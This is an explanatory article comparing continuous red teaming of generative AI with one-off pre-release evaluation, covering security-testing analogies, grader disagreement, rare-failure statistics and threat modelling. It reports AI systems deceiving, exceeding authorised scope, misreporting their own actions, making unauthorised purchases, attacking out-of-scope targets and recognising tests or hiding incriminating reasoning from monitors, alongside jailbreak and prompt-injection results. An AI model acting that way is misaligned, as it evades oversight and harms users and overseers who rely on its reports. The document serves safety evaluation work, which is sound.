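# Continuous adversarial testing of generative AI compared with one-off pre-release evaluation

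## How security testing came to be applied to harmful AI output

Generative AI systems produce new text, images, audio or video in response to requests. Content safety means preventing such a system from producing output that harms people or breaks its content policy, the developer's written rules on which outputs are not allowed. Developers usually test for this through pre-release evaluation, a set of safety tests run once on a near-final version to inform the decision to release it. Continuous adversarial testing carries on after release. People or programs deliberately try to make the system fail, both on a schedule and after changes or incidents. The idea comes from computer security, where specialists have for decades attacked their clients' systems with permission.

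Suppose a user asks a chatbot for advice on self-harm, and the chatbot's policy forbids anything that would help the user get hurt and calls for a kind reply that points to a crisis line. Training makes the model tend to answer that way. The developer may add a safety classifier, a separate model that checks requests or outputs and blocks those it judges harmful. Some users will look for a way around both the training and the classifier. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets the forbidden answer anyway. In red teaming, people or programs deliberately act as such users so that the developer learns of weaknesses early. A grader, which may be a person or another model, then reads each reply and decides whether it counts as a failure. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that obtain forbidden output.

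### What a penetration test involves

Of all security practices, testers of AI systems borrow most from the penetration test, an authorised attack on a computer system, within an agreed scope, to find weaknesses before real attackers do. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in *CHECK penetration testing*, compares it to a doctor's health check. In a 2008 guide, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divided the work into planning, discovery, attack and reporting.

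In the planning stage, before any testing, the client and the testers first agree on the scope, including the systems, dates and targets. The UK government, in *Vulnerability and penetration testing*, asks for a scope wide enough to cover the whole system. In its example, an attacker might persuade contact-centre staff to change the email address on someone's account, then use the forgotten-password page to get in. A test of the website alone would miss that. The client and the testers then agree on the rules of engagement, which Radack (2008), in *Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, describes as the detailed guidelines and constraints set before a test starts. The UK guidance, for instance, requires testers to agree to stop immediately if they disrupt the service.

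The testers then gather information about the target, compare it with databases of known weaknesses, and try to exploit those that look promising. A successful attack confirms that the weakness is real. It may also expose something deeper in the system, in which case the testers go back to gathering information. According to NIST, most tests look for combinations of weaknesses that together give more access than any single one would. The testers' report explains how severe each weakness is and how easily an attacker could exploit it. "Most important," Radack wrote, "the recommended actions should be carried out." The client makes the fix, and the testers attack again to check whether it works.

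Penetration testing is slow and expensive and can crash the system being tested, so many organisations did it once a year. A yearly test suits software that changes about that often. Ford (2026), in *Your annual penetration testing is already out of date*, argues that yearly testing is no longer suitable because cloud systems change weekly and developers release applications continuously. Ford is chief technology officer of a security company, Integrity360, and so has a commercial reason to want more testing. But public bodies also now favour more frequent testing. The UK government tells its teams to test frequently as they build, "not as a one-off check", and to automate the search for basic weaknesses as much as they can. The UK housing ministry's *How to do penetration tests* lists new third-party partners and significant new features among the changes that call for a test.

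Yearly security tests are still in use. UKHSA's *Penetration testing* (2025), a standard for software teams at the UK Health Security Agency, requires an independent test before the first release, at least once a year, and after any significant architectural change. It also recommends automated tools in the pipeline that builds and ships each new version. These tools catch common weaknesses early and cheaply, and skilled testers look for those the tools cannot detect.

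### From software to language models

Developers had a reason to apply security testing to chatbots' harmful output well before they had a method for it. In 2016 Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after hostile users provoked it into sending racist and sexually charged tweets to more than 50,000 followers. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) opens with the example of Tay. It was one of two papers from that year that set the pattern for later work, though the models they tested are now long out of date.

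Perez and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, automated the attacker's role by using one language model to write questions for a target chatbot. A classifier judged whether each answer was offensive. Half a million questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7 percent. Only 2.3 percent of the questions were offensive themselves, against 36 percent in a comparison set written by human adversaries, so the model was testing kinds of questions that the people mostly had not tried. When the team trained the attacking model to maximise offensive replies, its success rate rose above 40 percent, but 78 percent of its questions then contained the same word because it was repeatedly exploiting one weakness. Attackers, targets and graders of this kind remain the standard parts of automated red teaming, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and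 Security* (2026).

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic recruited 324 US crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attempts to get an AI assistant to say harmful things in open conversation. A prompt of fourteen example conversations, meant to make the model helpful, honest and harmless, had looked effective in the team's earlier tests on fixed inputs but made no discernible difference against the crowdworkers. Despite its size, the dataset of attempts lacked a class of successful attacks that staff found when they attacked the models informally, and the team saw no attempts to obtain harmful computer code.

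Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) reports that when the company began red teaming language models in mid-2022, there was a large literature on red teaming software but few standards for language models. By 2024 Anthropic had something closer to a security routine for some risks. Outside experts describe a threat and probe the model by hand, a language model turns their successful inputs into hundreds or thousands of variations, and the developer adds safeguards and tests whether they work.

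AI researchers seem to have adopted the attacks used in security testing but not much of the procedure around them. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) compared the stages of work reported in 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on security red teaming. Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component, but none reported agreeing terms before the engagement, scanning, or vulnerability analysis. Companies may do more in private than these research papers show. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that testers concentrate on the model and pay too little attention to the application and the people around it. It recommends adopting security's routines for continuous monitoring and incident response.

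### How far the analogy holds

The analogy is strong on the need to repeat tests. Jailbreakers adapt, as hackers do, and the target keeps changing. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that changes in the model, the surrounding software or user behavior can make a sound conclusion misleading "within days or weeks". They study independent auditing of the most advanced AI companies and draw lessons from several older industries. From penetration testing they take multiple rounds of attack and repair, agreed rules, and a report that ranks weaknesses by severity instead of giving a checklist's pass or fail. They want outside testers to supplement a company's own security staff, with legal protection for those who act in good faith and perhaps bug bounties (payments for reporting flaws).

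They also warned that if testers break in easily, real attackers with similar skill and effort probably can too. A failed test proves much less, since a real attacker may have more time, money or talent. The same asymmetry applies to chatbots, where chance makes a failed test even weaker evidence of safety.

A software exploit generally keeps working until someone changes the code. A language model draws its answers partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal nine times and a harmful answer the tenth. Ganguli and colleagues made use of this by showing their crowdworkers two candidate replies at each turn, which doubled the chances of catching a harmful one. Small tests can easily miss rare failures. If a request produces a harmful answer once in every thousand tries, a tester who tries it a hundred times has about a one-in-ten chance of seeing that answer, while a service that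 receives the request a million times will produce it roughly a thousand times.

A bigger difference is in what counts as a flaw. A penetration tester who reads a file that should have been out of reach has plainly found one, but there is no such clear line for harmful content. Ganguli and colleagues chose not to define "harmful" for their crowdworkers. When reviewers rated a sample of 1,000 conversations, they and the original attackers agreed poorly on which attacks had succeeded. Agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. It rose to 0.49 when the team reduced the five-point ratings to yes or no.

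Automated graders have not solved the problem. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight of them on the same 1,040 replies from two models, and the attack success rate ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 percent depending on the grader. The graders agreed unanimously on 928 replies, nearly all of them failed attacks. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies that a human annotator had marked as successful attacks. The first model looked less safe under one grader and the second looked less safe under another, but only the latter difference remained significant after statistical correction, and the human labels showed little difference between the models. Those labels came from a single co-author, so they are only a reference point. A company that changed graders between two rounds of testing could easily mistake the effect of the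 new grader for an improvement in safety.

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) argue in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* that whether an AI system's capability leads to harm depends not only on the output but also on who is using the system, for what purpose and in what circumstances. A frank description of how people injure themselves could help a school nurse but endanger a pupil. A content policy has to draw a line between the two, and people will reasonably disagree about where.

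Harmful AI output often involves no attacker, as when someone in distress gets a dangerous answer. Brundage and colleagues list deliberate misuse as one of four kinds of risk. The others include a system's own errors, such as false medical information, and social effects, such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. Perez and colleagues had already found that their chatbot gave offensive replies to innocent questions. A tester who imitates only attackers will miss these failures, so a red team for content also has to play ordinary and vulnerable users, which penetration testers don't train for.

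Sinha and colleagues nonetheless think that AI red teaming should become a branch of the security profession. They argue that attackers take the easiest route, whether the weakness lies in the model or in the code around it. This is their answer to the objection that AI systems differ in kind from other software and that applying security practices would impose the wrong structure on a young field. The argument is persuasive where there is an attacker but less so where the concern is a distressed user, although they do advise teams to consult psychologists when mental health is in scope.

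The comparison with security is weakest when it comes to repair. Programmers can often close a software hole with a small change to the code, but many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. Sinha and colleagues call them "unpatchable". Their example is the specially altered image that fools an image classifier, which researchers have studied for more than a decade with little progress on a defence. Ganguli and colleagues similarly found in 2022 that their best safety training made harmful replies rarer but still left many. Security has a few such cases, including Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors. Spectre has no general cure, so the industry blocks known exploits, adds layers of defence and tries to make attacks harder to carry out. This situation is closer to normal in content safety. A retest can often confirm that a software repair worked, but after a repair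 to a chatbot it gives a new failure rate for the attacks the testers tried, and somebody still has to decide whether that rate is low enough.

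## What a single evaluation before release can and cannot show

Developers usually decide whether to release a new model at the end of a pre-release evaluation. The large ones follow roughly the same steps.

### From content policy to release decision

Google's *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI*, a guide for developers, starts from the content policy. Testers work out how a model could break each rule and write prompts likely to make it do so. Some prompts are explicit requests for forbidden output. Others look innocent but touch on a subject, such as health or religion, where a model can go wrong without being provoked. Google suggests writing a few dozen examples per category by hand, then using software to generate more that vary in length, wording and topic. Classifiers label the model's answers, and human raters check the labels that have low confidence scores. This check matters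 most for loosely defined categories such as hate speech. The team then reports what share of the answers were safe, with examples of bad failures, and uses the report to help decide whether to launch.

Testers deliberately make the prompts harder than those in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published in September with the company's most capable model, describes a set of prompts based on difficult real conversations that earlier models had not handled well. The main measure was the share of responses that OpenAI's policies allow. OpenAI ran these tests without the classifiers and other safeguards used in the finished product, to see how the model behaves by itself. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average use.

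A model that refused everything would score perfectly on such a test, so developers also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 gave harmless replies at a high rate for nearly every kind of single harmful request tested, while its over-refusal rate was among the lowest of any recent model. In longer conversations aimed at reducing the harm from a risky activity, some of its replies were more detailed than Anthropic wanted. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that the company uses its own models to grade replies, with people checking the grades.

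Google also recommends that a group outside the development team run a separate evaluation at major milestones. That group withholds its test data from the developers and shares only general findings. Otherwise the developers might train the model on the test prompts, and it could then pass without being any safer on other requests.

Someone then has to compare the results with a threshold. For the most severe risks, such as help with major cyberattacks, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* forbids releasing a model above a certain capability level until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. For everyday content, the threshold often seems to be the previous model's performance. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra matched or outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across its safety evaluations, and Anthropic reported that Opus 5 was comparable to Opus 4.8. Such comparisons can show that a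 new model is less safe than the old one, but not whether the old one was safe enough.

### What the evaluation is good for

Testing before release can let a developer prevent a harm before any user encounters it. While testing a tool that let Claude operate a computer, Anthropic found that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam. Before the launch, the company built new ways to detect this and an option to switch the tool off for accounts that showed signs of misuse. If Anthropic had tested for this only after release, spammers might have discovered it first.

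The developer also controls the conditions, so it can compare two models fairly by giving them the same prompts. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, ran 1,810 indirect prompt injection attacks, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model will read. Within 15 attempts, the attacks had an estimated success rate of 8.5 percent against Astra and 27.0 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol. Live use rarely allows such a fair comparison because people give different models different tasks. OpenAI therefore replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks with each model before releasing Astra. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's.

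An evaluation can also stop a release. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. It did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of whether it reported its own actions accurately (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). The concern was alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers and users intend, rather than harmful content. The case still counts in favour of pre-release evaluation, because OpenAI gave up a model that people expected to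 be a major improvement (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

### How much a clean result rules out

Suppose a model gets through 3,000 test prompts without a single failure. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, and some simple arithmetic limits how far above. If the model failed on one request in every 1,000, the chance of 3,000 clean answers in a row would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. At any higher failure rate, such a clean run would be less likely still. Statisticians therefore put the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate at about 0.1 percent. (Dividing three by the number of tests gives nearly the same answer.)

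A service with a failure rate at that bound would produce 1,000 harmful answers a day from a million comparable requests. The real number may be far lower, or zero, but 3,000 prompts are too few to tell. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the testers would need about three million answers, none of them harmful.

The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent, but they often aren't. Suppose testers expand 60 handwritten prompts into 3,000 variants, much as Google suggests, and the variants of each prompt all pass or fail together. The testers have in effect run only 60 tests, so the upper bound is nearly 5 percent. Missed failures also raise the bound, which doubles if the grader misses half of them.

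A developer also cannot simply multiply the bound on the failure rate by its real traffic to estimate failures after release. Because testers choose hard prompts, a model that handles 3,000 of them will probably fail less often on ordinary requests. But if the testers overlooked some kind of request, their result does not limit how often the model could fail on it.

Attackers can also try again. If an attack works once in 1,000 tries, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent tries is 63 percent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). After 3,000 tries, it is 95 percent. A developer can slow attackers by limiting requests or closing accounts, but a thousand automated tries may cost very little.

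Some evaluations now account for repeated attempts. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, attackers adjust their approach over several turns, and a model passes only if it withstands all of a given number of attempts. Gray Swan's 8.5 percent figure is also based on repeated attempts. With one attempt per scenario, the figure would have been lower and Astra would have looked safer.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

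In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, got more information out of a small test by measuring how likely each prompt was to produce a failure. They call this the prompt's elicitation probability. Testers normally record only whether each reply was a failure. They can estimate the elicitation probability by sending the same prompt hundreds of times or, with less computation, by calculating the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful answer. Many jailbreaks that seem not to work have a small chance of working.

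If *n* prompts have elicitation probabilities *p₁* to *pₙ*, and the model answers each once, the chance of at least one harmful reply is

1 − (1 − *p₁*)(1 − *p₂*)…(1 − *pₙ*).

With 1,000 prompts that each have a probability of 0.001, this gives the same 63 percent as before. In practice the probabilities vary widely, and much of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. A small test will probably miss the worst prompts that users later send.

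The team found that the highest probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of prompts grows. They turn each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and compare each score with the share of prompts that scored at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with such things as record floods, gives some reason to expect a straight line at the far end when they plot the logarithm of that share against the score:

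log(share of prompts scoring at least *s*) ≈ *as* + *b*.

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. A test of 1,000 prompts is large enough to show how the scores rise from the top 1 percent to the top 0.1 percent. The extended line gives a forecast for the top 0.001 percent, roughly the worst prompt to expect among 100,000.

To check the method, the team had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested Claude models that are now old, using small samples to forecast the results for much larger ones. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72 percent of forecasts for the single worst prompt were that close. The average error for the worst prompt was 1.7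 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind, because they make a model look safer than it is. With this method, 34 percent of forecasts were too low, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

These forecasts are useful, but they depend on conditions that would not hold with real attackers. The small and large samples came from the same source, and nobody changed a request in response to the model's answers. The large samples were at most 1,000 times the size of the small ones, while Jones and colleagues note that deployed models handle billions of queries a day. They expect the trend to continue at that scale but lacked the resources to check. They also propose applying the method to live traffic, where a developer could keep updating the forecast as new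 kinds of request came in.

### Why a sound result goes out of date

Even a perfect forecast would apply only to the system the developer tested and the requests people were making at the time, and both change quickly. OpenAI says in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it can now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A model can keep its name through such changes. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that its scores for older models may differ from those it published at launch, because it may have tested later versions.

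The product around the model changes as well. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September 2026, and by 29 September it had added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Even a change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, can greatly affect the model's behaviour. In one OpenAI test of office tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol caused unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases 18.8 percent of the time. The rate fell to 8.0 percent after OpenAI added instructions on when to ask for the user's approval. If a developer removed or reworded such instructions after release, the rate could rise again.

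Safeguards can change within days of a launch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 is dated 9 June, and two days later the company added a note that the card described the initial version of some safeguards. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic as saying it had been wrong to make safeguards invisible to users. Visible safeguards are easier to work around, so Anthropic expected to block more harmless requests until it had improved its classifiers. Meanwhile, it was adjusting its biology and cybersecurity classifiers to block fewer of them. Such changes alter the balance between missing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, which is much of what a pre-release evaluation measures.

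New attacks can make a result obsolete even if the product stays the same. OpenAI tested Astra on a fixed set of jailbreaks that attacking models had developed against earlier GPT models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused less often than Astra, as OpenAI expected, because the attacks targeted those older models. The comparison therefore probably overstates Astra's advantage. OpenAI partly allowed for this by taking half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training and by running new automated attacks before the launch. Still, outsiders had not yet had months to look for weaknesses in Astra.

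A product may also reach people whom the original test did not cover. For users under 18, OpenAI applies stricter rules on subjects such as eating disorders and romantic role-play, and it runs separate tests. A chatbot that has passed only the adult tests could break the rules for teenagers as soon as they start using it.

Longer conversations are riskier because every reply is another chance to fail. If each reply had an independent 0.1 percent chance of breaking the content policy, a conversation with 200 replies would have an 18 percent chance of containing at least one violation. Real replies are not independent, because each one depends on the conversation so far. OpenAI notes that in its harder tests on self-harm and violence, a single message typically doesn't reveal the user's intent, but the whole conversation can. OpenAI also uses simulated users to test extended conversations about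 mental health, and it grades every reply instead of only the last.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. Google warns that capable models score close to 99 percent on some public benchmarks, which leaves little room to measure progress. OpenAI introduced its prompts from real conversations because models were doing too well on the older set. But results from a new test aren't directly comparable with earlier ones. OpenAI advises readers not to compare scores from different system cards directly, since its policies, graders and datasets change over time. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) points out that public expectations change too, so an answer that was acceptable at launch may not be a year later.

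### When a model recognises the test

A result can also be misleading on the day of the test if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". They usually measure it by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and counting how often the model mentions being tested.

When OpenAI replayed its staff's coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 percent of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8 percent. The rate was 0.76 percent in the original work, which several different models had done. After OpenAI excluded every task on which either Astra or Sol had shown awareness, Astra still received about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol, so the awareness the models expressed does not explain Astra's better result.

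Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found much higher rates when it spent three days testing a near-final version of Astra for deception and sabotage. Astra showed awareness in 50.6 percent of samples at its maximum reasoning effort. At a lower setting, it did so in 41.1 percent, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5. Given how often Astra showed awareness and how short the testing period was, Apollo concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

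It is less clear how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to mention being tested. The model's internal activity also seemed largely to distinguish tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour had so far been modest, though Anthropic thought the trend worth watching closely.

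A model that suspects it is being tested could look either safer or more dangerous than it is. OpenAI points out that a model may behave well because it expects to be graded, or carelessly because it believes nothing around it is real. The second possibility arose when the UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment. Astra attacked targets outside the scope of the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In its reasoning, Astra frequently raised the possibility that the environment was simulated. The institute could not yet tell how much this had influenced the attacks, so it could not tell how likely Astra would be to attack real systems.

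Reading the chain of thought may also become less informative. OpenAI found that Astra could control what it wrote in its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol could, and was less likely to include incriminating information. A model might therefore still detect that it is being tested even if its chain of thought rarely mentions it.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from alignment tests, which often place a model in an elaborate artificial setting. A request for hateful text may look much the same in a test as in real use, so evaluation awareness is probably a smaller problem for content safety, especially if testers take their prompts from real conversations. Where it is a problem, the developer has to make the test more like real use or examine real use directly, because repeating the same recognisable test after release won't solve it.

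## Drawing up a threat model for harmful content

A threat model is a structured account of who could cause or suffer harm, by what route, and how badly. Testers can start from one to avoid overlooking whole kinds of harmful request. Software teams have long used threat models to protect data and computers. The procedure for harmful content is similar, but testers have to consider many more kinds of people.

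A hypothetical example is an image-editing assistant open to the public. A user describes a picture, the assistant makes it, and the user asks for changes in plain language. At launch, users can edit only pictures the assistant has made and cannot upload photographs.

### The system and the people it could harm

The team first describes the whole product, not only the image model. In the example, a language model rewrites the user's request, a safety classifier checks the text, the image model draws the picture, and a second classifier checks the result. The product also stores pictures and creates sharing links. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advises teams to describe the system as it really operates, because AI systems often fail in the gaps between components. The image editor could have such a gap between edits. If the classifier checks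 each request separately, a series of harmless-looking changes could add up to a forbidden picture.

A good description also saves work. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on more than 80 operations by Microsoft's AI red team, recommends asking what a system can do and where people will use it. If a small model can't understand encoded text, testers needn't spend time on encoded requests. A model can do far more damage when summarising patient records than when helping someone write fiction.

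Next the team lists who could be harmed, before it considers attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues start from possible harms and work backwards to how someone could cause them, because they find this produces results more relevant to the real world. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, ask developers to consider individuals, vulnerable groups and society as a whole. The image editor's worst harm may fall on someone who has never used it, such as a singer whose face appears in a sexualised picture. The editor may also harm people who believe a faked picture or belong to a group that a picture demeans. Its users may include children and people in distress.

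### People who cause harm, deliberately or not

Specialists who deal with online abuse can help the team work out who might misuse the product. For *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape*, Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) held five six-hour workshops between March 2024 and January 2025, one each on child safety, election integrity, hate and harassment, scams, and violent extremism. The 43 participants worked in trust and safety, the work of protecting people from harmful content and behaviour online.

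Experts in all five workshops said that generative AI lets attackers produce more harmful material with less skill. Faking a picture of someone used to take time and knowledge of Photoshop. Now teenagers use "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. One child-safety expert said that anyone with a single photo online could become a victim. Another described seeing new AI-generated abuse images of a woman who had been abused years before. Platforms recognise known abuse images by their hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint, but a newly generated image has no match in the database.

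Some other threats are harder to see. An expert on extremism described image generators that worked fragments of terrorist propaganda into landscapes. Followers recognised the fragments, but social networks' moderation did not detect them. Extremists also make funny or anime-style pictures that people may share without understanding what they mean. A scams expert pointed out that one prompt can now produce disinformation in ten languages. In some cases, chatbots designed to be supportive had encouraged users who were planning attacks, with no recruiter involved.

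These accounts help fill in a list of actors but give little evidence of how common each threat is. Each subject had only one group of experts, and Google researchers ran the workshops in Google's offices. Kelley and colleagues call the results a snapshot of a fast-changing field.

A list of actors should also include people who mean no harm. Microsoft's red team makes room for them in its ontology, a set of five headings under which it describes every failure:

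- System: the model or product under test.
- Actor: the person the testers are imitating, who may be an attacker or an ordinary user.
- Tactics, techniques and procedures: the stages of an attack, the methods used at each stage, and the exact steps for reproducing it.
- Weakness: whatever made the failure possible.
- Impact: the harm that could follow.

In one case study, the system was a model that takes pictures and text as input and answers in text, and the actor was an attacker who wanted help with something illegal. The model usually refused requests made in text but often complied when the request was part of a picture. Bullwinkel and colleagues identified the weakness as insufficient safety training and the impact as illegal content. Testing only the text input would have made the model look much safer than it was.

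In another case study, the system was an image generator and the actor was an average user, not an attacker. The weakness was bias in the model, and the impact was pictures that could reinforce stereotypes. The testers wrote prompts about people in everyday scenes, such as a secretary talking to a boss, without mentioning gender. A single picture of a male boss and a female secretary would not prove bias, so they looked for a pattern by sending each prompt 50 times and labelling the people in the pictures by hand. Fifty pictures can reveal a strong bias but not a slight one, because even if a generator drew male and female bosses equally often, the share of men in a batch of 50 could easily be anywhere from 36 to 64 percent.

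Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful output is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attacker obtains it on purpose. That is plausible if the output hurts the user, but much less so if it is a sexualised picture of a classmate, because an attacker who wanted the picture is likely to spread it.

### What security frameworks leave out

The team now works out how each actor could cause each harm. Security specialists have ready-made lists for this, and the best known is STRIDE. IriusRisk's *Predicting the unpredictable* expands the name as spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. A team can check each part of a system for these six threats. For the image editor, STRIDE would help the team notice that a stranger might open someone's private pictures or take over an account. It would not help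 with a user who asks for a sexualised picture of a singer and gets one, because that user has logged in honestly and used the product for its purpose of making pictures.

The security consultant Adam Shostack accepts that STRIDE may not cover every threat from language models. *PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026) offers eight further prompts for discussion, including bias, hallucination and over-reliance. One suggested question is whether a model portrays company directors as white men, much like Microsoft's test with the secretary and the boss. But the list is for businesses that build on a language model, and it describes bias mainly as a risk to the business, which might break the law or be seen to give bad answers. No item covers people outside the system who appear in its output.

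*ATLAS* (2020), from the US research organisation MITRE, is a much larger public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and is updated regularly. The July 2026 version has 16 tactics, and every definition begins "The adversary is". The "Impact" tactic covers damage to an organisation's own AI systems and data. Harm to other people comes under a separate technique, *External Harms*, which covers adversaries who abuse a system to hurt its owner, its users or the public. The more specific entries are short. *Societal Harm* is a single sentence, with children's exposure to vulgar content as its example, and *User Harm* mentions financial and reputational harm to individual victims. The singer's case would fit loosely under one of these, but neither entry would help a tester decide what to try.

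ATLAS is more useful once the team knows which harm it is worried about. It describes attack techniques in detail and labels them "feasible", "demonstrated" or "realized", which gives a first indication of how likely they are. It also gives teams common names for these techniques.

Terms for describing attacks fit badly when the user isn't an attacker. In a third Microsoft case study, testers played users in distress to see how a chatbot would respond. Bullwinkel and colleagues listed one of the tactics as "Defense Evasion", ATLAS's term for avoiding detection, although someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts isn't trying to evade anything.

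For users who mean no harm, the team can start from three patterns that Microsoft describes. People overestimate what the system knows, use it for things it was not designed for, or accept its mistakes because the design makes them hard to spot. A user of the image editor might ask for a picture of edible mushrooms and then use it to identify mushrooms in the woods. A classifier that looks for sex and violence would not flag the picture.

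### Ratings and test objectives

The team then rates how severe and how likely each threat is. The table gives illustrative ratings for six threats to the image editor at launch. Severity runs from 1 to 4 and likelihood from 1 to 3.

| Threat | Actor | Severity | Likelihood | Test objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of children | People seeking or trading abuse images | 4 | 1 | With image generation switched off, check that the first classifier blocks direct and indirect requests |
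| Pictures that encourage self-harm | Users in distress | 4 | 1 | Hold long editing sessions as a user who becomes more distressed, and have clinicians judge the results |
| Sexualised images of real adults | Harassers, teenagers | 3 | 2 | As someone with no technical skill, try to obtain one of any of 200 public figures within 20 edits |
| Fake news photographs | Propagandists, jokers | 3 | 2 | Request false scenes of politicians and polling stations in ten languages, with local reviewers |
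| Disguised extremist propaganda | Recruiters | 3 | 1 | Check whether classifiers and reviewers notice extremist symbols in landscapes and cartoons |
| Demeaning stereotypes | Ordinary users | 2 | 3 | Request people in various jobs without giving gender or race, 50 times each, and count who appears |

Many organisations rank risks by multiplying severity by likelihood. In this table, that would give stereotypes a score of 6 and sexual images of children a score of 4, so the team would deal with stereotypes first. Microsoft argues that multiplication is falsely reassuring for products with very many users, because even very rare failures can happen many times a day. It therefore ranks threats by severity and uses likelihood to decide how to respond. Human reviewers may be able to handle rare, severe failures, but frequent ones need automated controls.

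If followed strictly, Microsoft's rule could put any imaginable catastrophe at the top of the list. The team can prevent much of this by using the description of the system to rule out threats that the product can't carry out. *AI security testing*, from the nonprofit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), gives likelihood a larger role. In its procedure, a system fails a test if the harm is unacceptable given how likely the attack is. But OWASP also warns against dismissing a severe outcome just because it rarely appeared in testing, so the two approaches may not differ much in practice.

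OWASP advises testers to judge harmful content by its audience and by how easily users could find the same material elsewhere. Availability is a useful test for dangerous instructions, which may already be easy to find online. It doesn't help with a fake picture of a particular person, which doesn't exist until the image editor makes it. The team may decide that no benefit could justify the risk of some outputs, and Microsoft recommends setting these "never do" boundaries early. Barrett and colleagues say developers should keep track of important risks even if they can't yet measure them.

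A good test objective specifies the person the tester is playing, the result that counts as a failure and the point at which to stop. The table's objective for public figures includes all three, unlike "Test for sexual content", so another team could repeat the test a year later and compare the results. The test in the first row also needs legal advice, because sexual images of children are illegal in nearly every country and testers who made one to prove a weakness could be committing a crime. For this reason, that test runs with image generation switched off.

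### From threat model to test plan

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published in October, divides a test into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described the phases in July, when the draft was open for public comment.

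The first two phases resemble those of a penetration test, except that the testers may identify the target's model family from the way it refuses requests. Next they map every point at which someone could reach or influence the system. Adding known threats to this map turns it into a test plan. A team that already has a threat model will have done much of this work.

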